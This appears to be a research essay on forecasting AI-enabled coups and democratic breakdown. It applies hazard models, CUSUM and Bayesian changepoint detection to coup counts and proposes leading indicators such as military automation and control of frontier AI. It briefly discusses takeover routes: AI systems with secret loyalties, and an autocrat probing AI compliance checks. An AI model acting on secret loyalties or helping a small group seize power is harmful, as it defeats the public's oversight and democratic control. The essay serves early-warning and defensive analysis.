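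In his interview, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% risk of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, and that the risk from existing political trends alone would be around 2%. The 2% corresponds to a hazard of 0.07% a year, the same as Treisman's estimate of American breakdown under V-Dem's ratings. With δ at 0.1 and a permanent break, the 10% implies a λ₁ of about 0.5% a year, about seven times the 0.07% rate.

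However, Davidson expects the danger to be temporary, because he thinks law-abiding AI systems could eventually make coups much harder than they are today. If the dangerous period lasts five years and the hazard then returns to its old level, the same 10% implies a hazard of about 1.9% a year during those five years. A single guess about the risk over 30 years is therefore compatible with either a small permanent rise in the hazard or a larger, brief one.

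Asking more experts does not necessarily help. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, faced a similar problem with engineered viruses, which might suddenly make the world more dangerous. He took the size of the increase from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and most of the rest subject experts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and debated in mixed groups, but by Clancy's estimate, the experts' forecasts still implied an annual risk of human extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did.

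When experts disagree widely about λ₁, the highest estimate can dominate the average of their forecasts. Suppose one expert thinks λ₁ will be 0.2%, the same as today's hazard, and another thinks it will be 20%. In the worked example, their ten-year risks are 2% and 41%, which average 21%. A forecaster who used a λ₁ of 2%, midway between the two on a log scale, would get 8.1%. Averaging the risks is correct if each expert is equally likely to be right, but almost all of the average then comes from the pessimist's figure. The two risks are worth publishing separately, so that readers can see how much the average depends on one person.

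### What researchers have modelled so far

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a model that fits an AI-caused break to data on coups or democratic breakdown. The closest work leaves out AI, uses no data, or concerns a different danger.

For coups, *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* is probably the best starting point, because a researcher could change one part of its model at a time to represent an effect of AI. The researcher would still have to assume the size of each change.

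*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) instead presents a theoretical model of takeovers, in which an autocrat inherits an administration that relies on AI and searches for actions that pass its compliance checks but weaken democracy. Each action has some probability of passing and some probability of lasting long enough to matter. Because the autocrat can try many parts of the administration, the chance that at least one attempt works can be high even if each attempt is unlikely to work. A forecaster could use these probabilities to estimate λ₁ for takeovers, but would first need values for them.

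Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, come closest in method. They model the danger that a country will secretly build nuclear weapons, and they let the hazard climb as AI improves. Their model tracks the gap between the technology that helps a country hide a weapons programme and the technology that helps others detect one:

λ(t) = λ₀ × [1 + 3σ(0.1 × (gap − 40))]

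Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the hazard can at most quadruple. The hazard stays near its starting value while detectors are ahead and rises steeply as the gap approaches 40 points. The initial hazard of 5% a year has some historical support, since the secret programmes discovered since 1991, excluding those that began before then, imply about 6%.

In Allison and Herzog's most extreme scenario, the capability of the technology for hiding a programme at first doubles every seven months. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is 0.40 if the hazard stays constant (a 33% chance of at least one) and 1.44 if it can climb (a 76% chance). Most of the danger in the second case therefore comes from assuming that more countries would try. Allison and Herzog say they chose the parameters behind this assumption for plausibility, not from precedent, and they present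 the model as a way to structure the analysis, not as a prediction. A coup model of the same form would also depend on parameters that were not drawn from precedent.

A forecaster can also start from a judgment about total risk and work backwards to a hazard rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI advances at full speed for 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. It assumes that the hazard grows exponentially as AI advances, and sets the parameters so that the total probability comes to 75%. A constant hazard of 0.92 a year would give the same total, but would put more of the danger early. The paper describes its numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of risk. The technique is useful for making someone's beliefs consistent, but fitting a judgment precisely doesn't make the judgment more accurate.

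Clancy's model deals most directly with not knowing what comes next. It assumes a constant chance each year that the world leaves the period in which past trends are informative, whether through explosive economic growth, nuclear war or something else. Clancy leaves the world after that break undescribed. He can do so because he is comparing two policies and assumes at first that the choice between them makes no difference after the break. This approach doesn't work for a coup forecaster, who wants to know the risk after the break.

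### Averaging the two models

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will cause a break does not have to choose between the models. Model averaging weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right. With a weight of 30% on the break model in the worked example and 70% on the constant hazard, the ten-year risk is

0.30 × 8.1% + 0.70 × 2.0% = 3.8%

Pesaran and colleagues also averaged models, but they could get the weights from data. Their models differed in how many breaks had already occurred, so each gave the observed interest rates a different probability. They started with equal weights and, after updating on the data, gave 82% to the model with six past breaks and 18% to the one with seven.

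Weighting models by how well they fit past data doesn't work for a break that AI might cause in the future. A constant-hazard model and a break model with the same λ₀ make identical forecasts for every year before AI could have had any effect, so they give the historical record the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the models' weights don't change. An excellent record since 1950 therefore gives the constant-hazard model no advantage over the break model.

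New data from one country will distinguish between the constant-hazard model and the break model very slowly. Suppose five years pass without a breakdown. The probability of this was 99.0% under the constant-hazard model and 97.2% under the break model, so observing it multiplies the odds on the break model by 0.98 and lowers its weight from 30% to 29.6%.

After five quiet years, the forecast for the following ten years rises from 3.8% to 4.9%. Those years are only weak evidence against the break model, and under that model the break could have happened unnoticed during them. If the break model is right, there is now a 38% chance that the country already has the higher hazard, and its risk over the next decade is 12%. A forecaster with no other evidence should therefore become slightly more worried as quiet years pass. In practice there would be other evidence, such as whether armies had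 automated anything. If they still had not, the break would probably not have happened yet, and the forecast should not rise.

The weight has to be based on arguments about mechanisms and on experience with other technologies. That experience favours a fairly low weight, but not overwhelmingly. Nobody has clearly traced a break in coup risk to the telegraph, radio, aircraft, television or the internet. If each of the five had independently had a 30% chance of causing a large rise in risk, there would have been a 17% chance that none did. That is low enough to count somewhat against a 30% estimate, but not to rule it out for a technology that could replace soldiers.

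### Whether the prior decides the answer

The 8.1% depends entirely on numbers the forecaster chose. With a λ₁ of 10%, the ten-year risk would be 28%, and with a λ₁ of 0.02% it would be 1.3%. No observation so far favours any of these values over the others. A sceptic can reasonably object that the forecaster assumed the conclusion and used an integral to present it as a finding.

The usual reply is that a constant hazard is also a prior. It is the same formula with δ set to zero, which makes a break impossible. This is a strong claim, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. A forecaster who believed in a constant hazard could see coups increase tenfold and still attribute the increase to chance. The claim also contradicts the historical record, in which coup rates have shifted before.

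This reply refutes a δ of zero, but it doesn't show that δ is 0.1 or that the hazard will rise tenfold. A sceptic could accept that breaks happen, use the historical break rate of 0.9% a year, and get a ten-year risk of 2.7% even with the tenfold rise. Since some breaks make democracy safer, the sceptic's figure could be even lower. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI makes a break much more likely than in the past, and how bad the break would be.

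People who disagree about how much weight to give the break model may still be able to agree on what to do. Suppose a government would pay for precautions, such as audits of military AI, if the ten-year risk were above 3%. With the numbers in the worked example, it should pay if the break model's weight is above 17%. If the hazard after the break were 10% a year instead of 2%, a weight of 4% would be enough.

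## How long event counts take to reveal a break

New coups and breakdowns should eventually show whether the break model or the constant-hazard model is right. Retrospective tests are poor at finding recent breaks, so a forecaster who wants a warning needs a method that updates with each year's count and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough.

### A running score

The standard method is the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The forecaster names a rate before the break, λ₀, and a higher rate after it, λ₁. Each year, the forecaster adds the natural log of that year's likelihood ratio (for λ₁ against λ₀) to a running score, resets the score to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, give the version for Poisson counts, which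 they adapt to detect bursts of gamma rays from a satellite. With n events in the year,

new score = max[0, old score + n log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)]

Suppose the forecaster is watching for a doubling of successful coups worldwide, from 1.5 a year to 3. The starting rate matches Powell and Thyne's count of 12 successful coups in the eight years from 2003 to 2010. Each successful coup adds 0.69 to the score, and each year subtracts 1.5. An alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to a score of 3.0. In this illustrative series, the rate doubles at the start of year 6.

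| Year | Successful coups | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | +1.27 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.11 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 3 | +0.58 | 1.74 |
| 9 | 2 | −0.11 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 4 | +1.27 | 2.90 |
| 11 | 3 | +0.58 | 3.48 |

The alarm comes at the end of year 11, six years after the break.

Without the reset, detection would take much longer. At 1.5 coups a year, the score falls by 0.46 a year on average, so after 30 years it would be about −14. If the coup rate then doubled, the score would take about 24 years just to return to zero. A constant-hazard estimate responds so slowly because it lets old quiet years offset the evidence of a recent break, and the reset prevents this.

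A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated data whose average shifts at observation 500 by too little to see by eye. A threshold of 2 catches the shift 60 observations later, while a threshold of 1 gives a false alarm at observation 112. The trade-off for the coup example is roughly as follows.

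| Likelihood ratio that triggers the alarm | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Average delay if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 years | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 120 years | 5.6 years |
| 100 | 650 years | 8 years |

Each step down the table multiplies the time to a false alarm by about five but adds only two or three years to the delay in detecting a break. In general, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold score, while the delay grows in proportion to it.

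Replacing the CUSUM with another method would not shorten the delay much. Xie and colleagues report that later work proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no procedure has a shorter average delay in the worst case than a slightly modified version of Page's CUSUM. However, the proof assumes that the forecaster knows the event rates both before and after the break, which a coup forecaster does not.

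Choosing the wrong λ₁ can delay detection. If the forecaster is watching for a doubling, the score tends to rise only when the true rate is above 2.16 coups a year. After a real increase from 1.5 to 2 a year, the score would keep falling back to zero, and any alarm would come mostly by luck. A gradual increase causes a similar problem. If the rate climbed steadily from 1.5 to 3 over ten years, the score would not start to build until the fifth year, and the alarm would come about 12 years after the climb began. Ward and colleagues deal with an unknown λ₁ by calculating the score for every possible increase at once. This requires a somewhat higher threshold, as does searching for an unknown break date.

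λ₀ is uncertain too. Twelve coups in eight years are compatible with any rate from about 0.8 to 2.6 a year. If the true rate had been 2.5 all along, the score would climb steadily although nothing had changed.

### Tracking the time since the last break

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that needs neither rate in advance. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last break. Each year the run length either grows by one or, if a break occurs, drops to zero. Because the run length is not observed, the algorithm stores a probability for every possible value and updates them all when a new count arrives.

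For coups, the algorithm would estimate a coup rate for each possible run length, using only the years in that run and the gamma prior described earlier. It then multiplies each run length's probability by the probability of the new count at that rate. It assigns a share δ (the yearly chance of a break) of each product to a run length of zero, and the rest to a run one year longer. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. The forecast for next year is the average of the estimated rates, weighted by these probabilities.

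The method does well when data are plentiful. Adams and MacKay tested it on a series of 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, and its estimated breaks closely matched abrupt changes in the rock. The forecast also becomes less certain immediately after a break, as it should, because the new run contains so few observations.

Coups are much rarer. Suppose that δ is 2%, that the prior is equivalent to two years with three coups, and that the record so far is 18 years with 27 coups. The true rate then doubles to three coups a year, and each of the next five years has exactly three. After those five years, the probability that a break occurred during them has risen only from 10% to 11%. The forecast for the following year is 1.9 coups, far below the true rate of 3.

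A CUSUM would have reached a likelihood ratio of 18 on the same five years. It does much better because the forecaster supplies both the old and new rates. In the Bayesian method, the old rate has to be estimated from 27 coups, and a slightly higher old rate explains much of the increase. The prior is also spread over many possible new rates, most of which fit badly. A longer record and a narrower prior would both speed up the Bayesian method. The delays in the rest of this section assume known rates, so they are optimistic.

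### How much evidence a year brings

The likelihood ratio for a year with n events has the natural log

n log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

After the break, n averages λ₁. The average evidence per year is therefore

K = λ₁ log(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Dividing the threshold score by K gives the approximate time to an alarm. Xie and colleagues give the same ratio as the value the delay approaches when the forecaster tolerates very few false alarms. For an ordinary threshold, the ratio is only a guide, because the score moves in jumps and chance can shorten or lengthen the delay.

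If successful coups worldwide double from 1.5 to 3 a year, K is 3 × 0.693 − 1.5, or 0.58. A likelihood ratio of 20 corresponds to a score of 3.0, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.58, or five years, which is close to the 5.6 years in the earlier table.

If each of the five states with the most advanced AI has a 0.2% annual hazard of democratic breakdown, as in the previous section's worked example, their combined hazard is 0.01 a year. If AI raises that combined hazard tenfold, to 0.1, K is 0.1 × 2.303 − 0.09, or 0.14, and the alarm takes about 21 years.

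A tenfold rise in risk in the countries that matter most would take four times as long to detect as a doubling worldwide, because those countries have so few events.

| Illustrative rise in the hazard | Events needed for a ratio of 20 | Years, worldwide (from 1.5 a year) | Years, five AI states (from 0.01 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42 | 18 | 2,800 |
| 2 times | 16 | 5 | 780 |
| 3 times | 7 | 1.5 | 230 |
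| 10 times | 2 | 0.14 | 21 |

Detecting a tenfold rise from 0.01 to 0.1 events a year takes only about two events, but at the higher rate two events take 20 years on average. There is a 74% chance (e^−0.3) that no events occur in the first three years after the break. Each of those quiet years would count slightly against a break, with a likelihood ratio of 0.91.

A single breakdown would not be enough to establish a break either. Its likelihood ratio is at most 10, the ratio of the two hazards, and less if quiet years came before it. A forecaster who had given the break a 10% probability would then put it at 53% at most, and one who had given it 1% would put it at 9% at most. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take two breakdowns among the five states within about 18 years of each other. The chance of two in the first three years is only 4%, and in the first ten years 26%. A single breakdown could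 exceed a ratio of 20 only if the hazard had risen more than twentyfold.

Delays this long occur in the study of political violence. No war between great powers on the scale of the world wars has broken out since 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) used simulations to estimate how long this "long peace" would have to last before chance became an implausible explanation. If large wars continued at the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years, the peace would have to last about another 100 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Many people already take the long peace as proof that the world has changed.

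### Attempts, plots and near misses

Counting more events can shorten the wait. About half the attempts on Powell and Thyne's list succeeded, so including failures roughly doubles the count. If attempts and successes rise by the same factor, K also doubles, and the worldwide delay falls from about five years to 2.6. The Cline Center, which also records conspiracies, now lists 1,161 events since 1945, about 2.5 times the number of realized coups. Counting all of them would cut the delay to about two years.

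Counting near misses would help even more in the five AI states. Suppose there are five failed attempts or serious plots for every breakdown, and that AI multiplies them by ten too. The combined hazard of breakdowns and near misses then rises from 0.06 to 0.6 a year. Counting both kinds of event, rather than breakdowns alone, cuts the detection delay from 21 years to 3.6 and the chance of seeing no events in the first three years from 74% to 17%. Near misses are probably the most valuable additional data that a monitor of rich democracies could collect, because a failed plot provides as much evidence as a successful one and does far less damage.

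Plots are the least reliable events to count. Powell and Thyne point out that many are too minor for large news organizations to report. An insecure ruler who fabricated three in a year could also trigger the alarm. Even real events are hard to classify. The Cline Center first recorded an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. One such change would hardly affect a worldwide total, but with only five countries it could decide whether there was an alarm.

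In the global-games model, AI could raise the success rate without raising the number of attempts, so near misses also may not rise along with successes. Forecasters should therefore score attempts and breakdowns separately. There might be no failed attempts or leaked plots before a takeover that uses AI systems with secret loyalties, which Forethought considers especially dangerous.

Researchers also keep adding past events to lists of coups. The Cline Center's last two substantial updates, in January 2025 and February 2026, added 161 events. Only 48 came from its regular annual reviews, and the other 113 came from checking its list against other datasets, including events that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. A forecaster who treated every added event as new would mistake this archival work for a surge in coups. Scoring only events from the latest year avoids most of this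 problem, but some of those events will be missing at first. Powell and Thyne keep archived versions of their data, so a forecaster can at least test an alarm on what the list contained at the time.

### Pooling countries

Fifty independent democracies with the same hazards as the five AI states would provide ten times as much evidence a year, so they would reveal a tenfold rise in about two years instead of 21.

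They would do so only if the break reached all 50. If it reached only the five AI states, the combined hazard would rise from 0.10 to 0.19 a year, and the alarm would take about 94 years to sound. Pooling would make detection more than four times slower, because the unaffected countries add noise but no evidence of the break. In the worldwide count of successful coups, the same break would raise the rate from 1.5 to 1.59 a year, which would take more than 1,000 years to detect.

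Another option is to keep a separate score for each country and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys methods for monitoring many series together. As with one series, the usual aim is the shortest delay that keeps the average time to a false alarm above some acceptable length. But 50 scores give 50 chances of a false alarm each year, so the threshold has to rise from 3.0 to roughly 6.9 to keep the overall rate about the same. This more than doubles the delay.

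The best compromise is to pool countries that would plausibly be affected together, such as those with similarly automated armies. The forecaster has to choose these countries before seeing where the coups happen. Contagion is a further problem, because one coup may prompt others in neighbouring countries. Treating those coups as independent would overstate the evidence for a break.

### Democracy scores

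Democracy scores avoid the shortage of events because every country receives a score every year, and they can respond strongly to a sudden change. The V-Dem Institute finds that only six one-year falls since 2000 were larger than the United States' fall in 2025. Five came with military coups, in Fiji, Thailand (twice), Myanmar and Burkina Faso, and the sixth came with a self-coup in Tunisia. Countries that turned more autocratic in recent decades typically took about ten years to fall as far as the United States did in one.

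At that slower pace, the scores give a late warning. V-Dem starts counting an episode when a country's electoral democracy score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, but it lists the country as "autocratizing" only once the falls add up to more than 0.1. If a score drops by 0.018 a year, that happens in the sixth year. V-Dem then dates the episode back to its beginning, so later researchers see a decline starting in year 1 that nobody using the list at the time could have seen before year 6. V-Dem sets the threshold high to keep measurement error from producing false alarms, but this delays detection, as raising the threshold of a CUSUM does.

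V-Dem warns that its counts for the last couple of years may rise for this reason, and the count for 2021 already has. The decline in the average country's liberal democracy score also took years to detect. The score peaked in 2012, but its fall from that peak has been statistically significant only since 2020.

V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, adding experts and correcting scores for past years. Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95, with 87 as the best estimate. If three or four democracies seemed to break down in one year, the change could easily be measurement error.

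Alarming news about AI might also lead experts to rate countries lower, including for earlier years. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, tested for this kind of bias using the dates on which experts made their V-Dem ratings. Dramatic recent events in a country did affect how experts rated its past, but the effect was small and mostly limited to closely related questions. This result is reassuring about ordinary news but less informative about AI, which experts everywhere are reading about at the same time.

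A more basic limitation is that a falling score measures damage already under way. It can provide warning of a slow takeover before democracy ends. But in a coup, the score falls because the coup has happened, and V-Dem doesn't publish the score until the following March.

### When the warning comes too late

These delays would matter less if the transition to transformative AI took 50 years and countries could recover from each breakdown. Suppose instead that the dangerous period lasts five years, as in one reading of Davidson's estimate, and that the hazard in the five AI states is ten times its old level throughout. The chance of at least one breakdown is then 39%. The likelihood ratio reaches 20 only after a second breakdown, and the chance of at least two is 9%. In about three-quarters of the cases where a breakdown occurs, the ratio would not reach 20 before the period ended.

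The forecaster could lower the threshold so that a single breakdown triggers the alarm. The average delay would fall from about 21 years to ten, but there would be a false alarm about once a century. This might be worthwhile for a country that can restore its democracy, or for the four others if they still have time to take precautions. The alarm would come too late to help the first country if an automated army makes the new ruler impossible to remove, and if that country leads the world in AI, the others may also have little time.

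No threshold can produce an alarm before the first event, because until then every quiet year lowers the probability of a break. Counting near misses might give an earlier warning if some plots fail and become public. Otherwise, a count of breakdowns cannot give a warning in time when the transition is short or the first coup is irreversible.

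## Evidence other than coups that a break has begun

Before AI might change the risk of coups or democratic breakdown, it has to become able to do the work of soldiers and officials, armies and ministries have to deploy it, and that deployment has to reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler or plotter needs. Forecasters can measure signs of each step before any government falls, so these signs could give warning years earlier than event counts.

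The earliest signs are the weakest, because the process can stop at any step. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 60% chance that sufficiently capable AI will exist by 2030. If it does, there is a 40% chance that some army will deploy it widely by then, a 50% chance that deployment will let the ruler do without most soldiers, and a 50% chance that the hazard will then rise. The chance of all four is 6%. Learning that capable AI exists would raise that to 10%, while learning that a ruler can do without most soldiers would raise it to 50%.

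### Breaks in the capability data

AI capability has by far the best data, and researchers have already found breaks in it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The second was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The third combined mathematics tests, and the fourth was a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML.

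Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It judged each curve by how well the curve predicted data left out of the fit. Epoch first fitted the curve to the early models only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also ran a version that filled in the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

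Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit these best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't clearly distinguish a single break from a gradual speed-up. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, though that measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

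The three measures that accelerated are mostly tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check. Commanding a battalion and running a tax office are probably harder to check.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the index to April 2024, when growth in the best score rose by 90%, and the break in the time horizon to October 2024, when growth rose by 40%. But different companies may hold the best score at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist analysed the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) and found that the 2024 break came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their rate of progress showed a similar doubling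 in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, at different times, and treating the two companies' speed-ups as successive doublings of one trend would wrongly suggest that the rate of progress had quadrupled. Pooled data on countries can mislead in the same way when armies automate at different times.

A measure of how well AI models predict text gives a different date. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports this measure for OpenAI's models at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called loss, and it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

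In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected line segments to the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. The segments fit best when joined at February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The multiple ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

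This break is close to the end of a short series, where change-point estimates are least reliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises two further problems. The code sample is small, and the figures may not correct for a 2024 change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and exaggerated the later break.

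The fall in loss may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and the models of 2026 may simply have brought two years of delayed improvements at once. If so, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas loss could keep falling quickly through 2027 if AI is speeding up the research itself. The existing curve alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but another year of data should help.

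The two kinds of measure disagree to a surprising extent. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch's index rose from 126 to 152. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this can happen because loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In early 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this skill does not always improve when loss does.

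METR has looked more directly at whether AI is speeding up AI research, which matters for the date of any political break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the evaluators spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speed-up factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is just getting the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

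None of these breaks shows that a political break has occurred. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The same applies to the ability to replace soldiers. A capability series also cannot distinguish one country from another. Faster progress is a good reason to raise δ, the yearly chance of a break, but showing that the break had happened would take evidence from armies and governments.

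### How far rulers still depend on people

The most direct measure of dependence is the smallest number of people who would have to cooperate for an illegal order to succeed, such as an order to close parliament and hold the capital for a week. No international dataset seems to record this number, but a defence ministry or legislature could estimate it by listing the steps of such an operation and counting the people who could refuse at each step.

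Counting weapons is a poor substitute for counting the people whose cooperation a coup would need. Suppose that two armies each have 10,000 armed drones. Each drone in the first army needs its own pilot, while ten officers can command all the drones in the second. The weapons count is the same for both, but a plotter would have to persuade thousands of pilots in the first army and only ten officers in the second. Mechanics and suppliers could still obstruct the second army, though probably not within a week.

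The size of an army is easier to find out, but an ageing population or a peace treaty can shrink an army without machines replacing soldiers who could refuse orders. A more useful figure would be the number of people needed per unit of force, such as per 1,000 armed machines ready for use. Purchase contracts can supply part of this figure, because contracts for police and military systems often specify how many operators a system needs. The research on Chinese facial recognition described earlier used local governments' purchases in a similar way.

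The dependence of ministries and tax offices on AI should be measured by the share of decisions that take effect without an official's approval and that no official can block. Surveys of AI use are nearly useless for this, because they count an official who drafts letters with a chatbot the same way as a system that stops someone's pension without human approval. It also matters who can change the system's instructions. A leader still needs officials if a change requires a public regulation and the agreement of several departments, but if the leader's own office can make it overnight, officials have mostly lost the power to refuse, even if they all keep their jobs.

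Control of the most advanced AI is easier to measure, at least for models on the market. In Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150, with overlapping margins of error. xAI's best scored 147 and Alibaba's 145. Alibaba's model, released in September 2025, scored slightly lower than one OpenAI had released five months earlier. Anthropic has since taken the lead, according to nostalgebraist. A small lead that changes hands is evidence against exclusive access, the third of Forethought's risk factors.

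However, if the danger comes from a company's own leaders, the comparison should use internal models rather than released ones. OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public one. A forecaster would want to know how many months pass between when a company's staff can use a model and when rivals and government auditors can use one as good. Companies disclose this only occasionally. A gap of a few months is normal because companies test models before release, but at the current pace of progress, a gap of a year or more would give a few people a large advantage.

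Labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is the sign that economists measure best, but it is the least direct. Forethought's comparison of AI with oil is the reason to watch it, but it is a very poor measure of whether machines are replacing soldiers. If workers in a hypothetical country receive 55% of national income, and soldiers and police account for 1.5 of those 55 percentage points, replacing half of the soldiers and police with machines would lower the share to about 54%, a change that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

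Labour's share of income can also fall for reasons other than AI. In the United States it has drifted down since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work, and economists have blamed imports, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. The share could therefore fall a long way while every soldier could still refuse orders. It could also stay almost the same even if AI freed a ruler from needing soldiers. The share of government revenue that comes from the ten largest taxpayers would be a better test of the oil comparison, because it measures how much the government depends on a few taxpayers it would have to please.

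### Changed relations in politics

Political data can give evidence of a break before there are enough coups to estimate a new rate, if coups or breakdowns occur in countries where the risk was thought to be very low. Suppose that 30 democracies are richer and older than any that failed in Treisman's data, excluding failures caused by foreign occupation, and that each has a 0.07% risk of breakdown a year. They should produce about 0.1 breakdowns in five years. The chance of at least one is 10% and the chance of two or more is 0.5%, so two breakdowns would be hard to dismiss as chance.

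That calculation depends on the 0.07% annual risk. At 0.6%, the highest of Treisman's estimates for the United States, the 30 countries would have a 59% chance of at least one failure in five years without any break. A forecaster can reduce this dependence by comparing rich democracies with poor ones. If failures exceed the model's predictions only in rich countries, the protective effect of income has probably weakened. If the excess appears only in rich countries with automated armies, AI becomes a plausible cause.

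The number of people in a plot is potentially even more informative. The global-games study found no coup that succeeded with very little support, so a single clear case would be strong evidence of a break. If at most 1% of successful coups used to have so little support, and a break raised the proportion to a quarter, one case would have a likelihood ratio of at least 25. Researchers would have to judge support from what happened before the plotters won, because people tend to join the winning side afterwards, so a coup by ten people can soon look popular.

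The table lists possible readings of these signs. The first two rows concern when a break might come, and the rest concern whether one has begun.

| Sign | Reading in late 2026 | Would count for a break | Would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability indices | Faster growth since 2024, mostly in code and mathematics | AI matches people at command and administration | Progress stays limited to tasks a computer can check |
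| Pretraining loss | At OpenAI, falling about seven times faster since February | Fast fall continues through 2027 | Fall slows as a backlog runs out |
| People needed to use force | No regular figures; armies have barely automated | One officer can direct hundreds of armed machines | Several people must approve each use |
| Decisions that no official can block | No regular figures | They include policing, taxes or elections | Officials keep a veto and use it |
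| Control of leading AI | Several companies close together, but internal models are ahead | One group leads everyone else by a year or more | Rivals and auditors catch up within months |
| Labour's share of income | In the United States, lower than in 2000 | Sharp fall, with revenue from a few AI companies | No change from the earlier trend |
| Rich, old democracies | United States no longer a liberal democracy in V-Dem's ratings | Two or more breakdowns in five years | Failures stay in line with predictions |
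| Support for successful coups | None with very little support in data to 2021 | One clear success by a tiny group | Plotters still need wide support |

### Whether the ratings can be trusted

Several of the political signs rely on experts' ratings of democracy, and political scientists disagree about whether the recent decline in those ratings is real. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) compared the ratings with facts that take less judgment to measure, such as how well incumbents do in elections, legal limits on leaders, and attacks on journalists. For example, if democracy were declining worldwide, one would expect incumbents to lose less often. They found little evidence in these facts that democracy had declined globally over the previous decade, although the expert ratings had fallen.

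Little and Meng consider two explanations. Experts surrounded by alarming news may have become harsher judges, so that a country with unchanged institutions now gets a lower score. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng concede they cannot rule out the second explanation, but argue that the evidence does not justify believing it.

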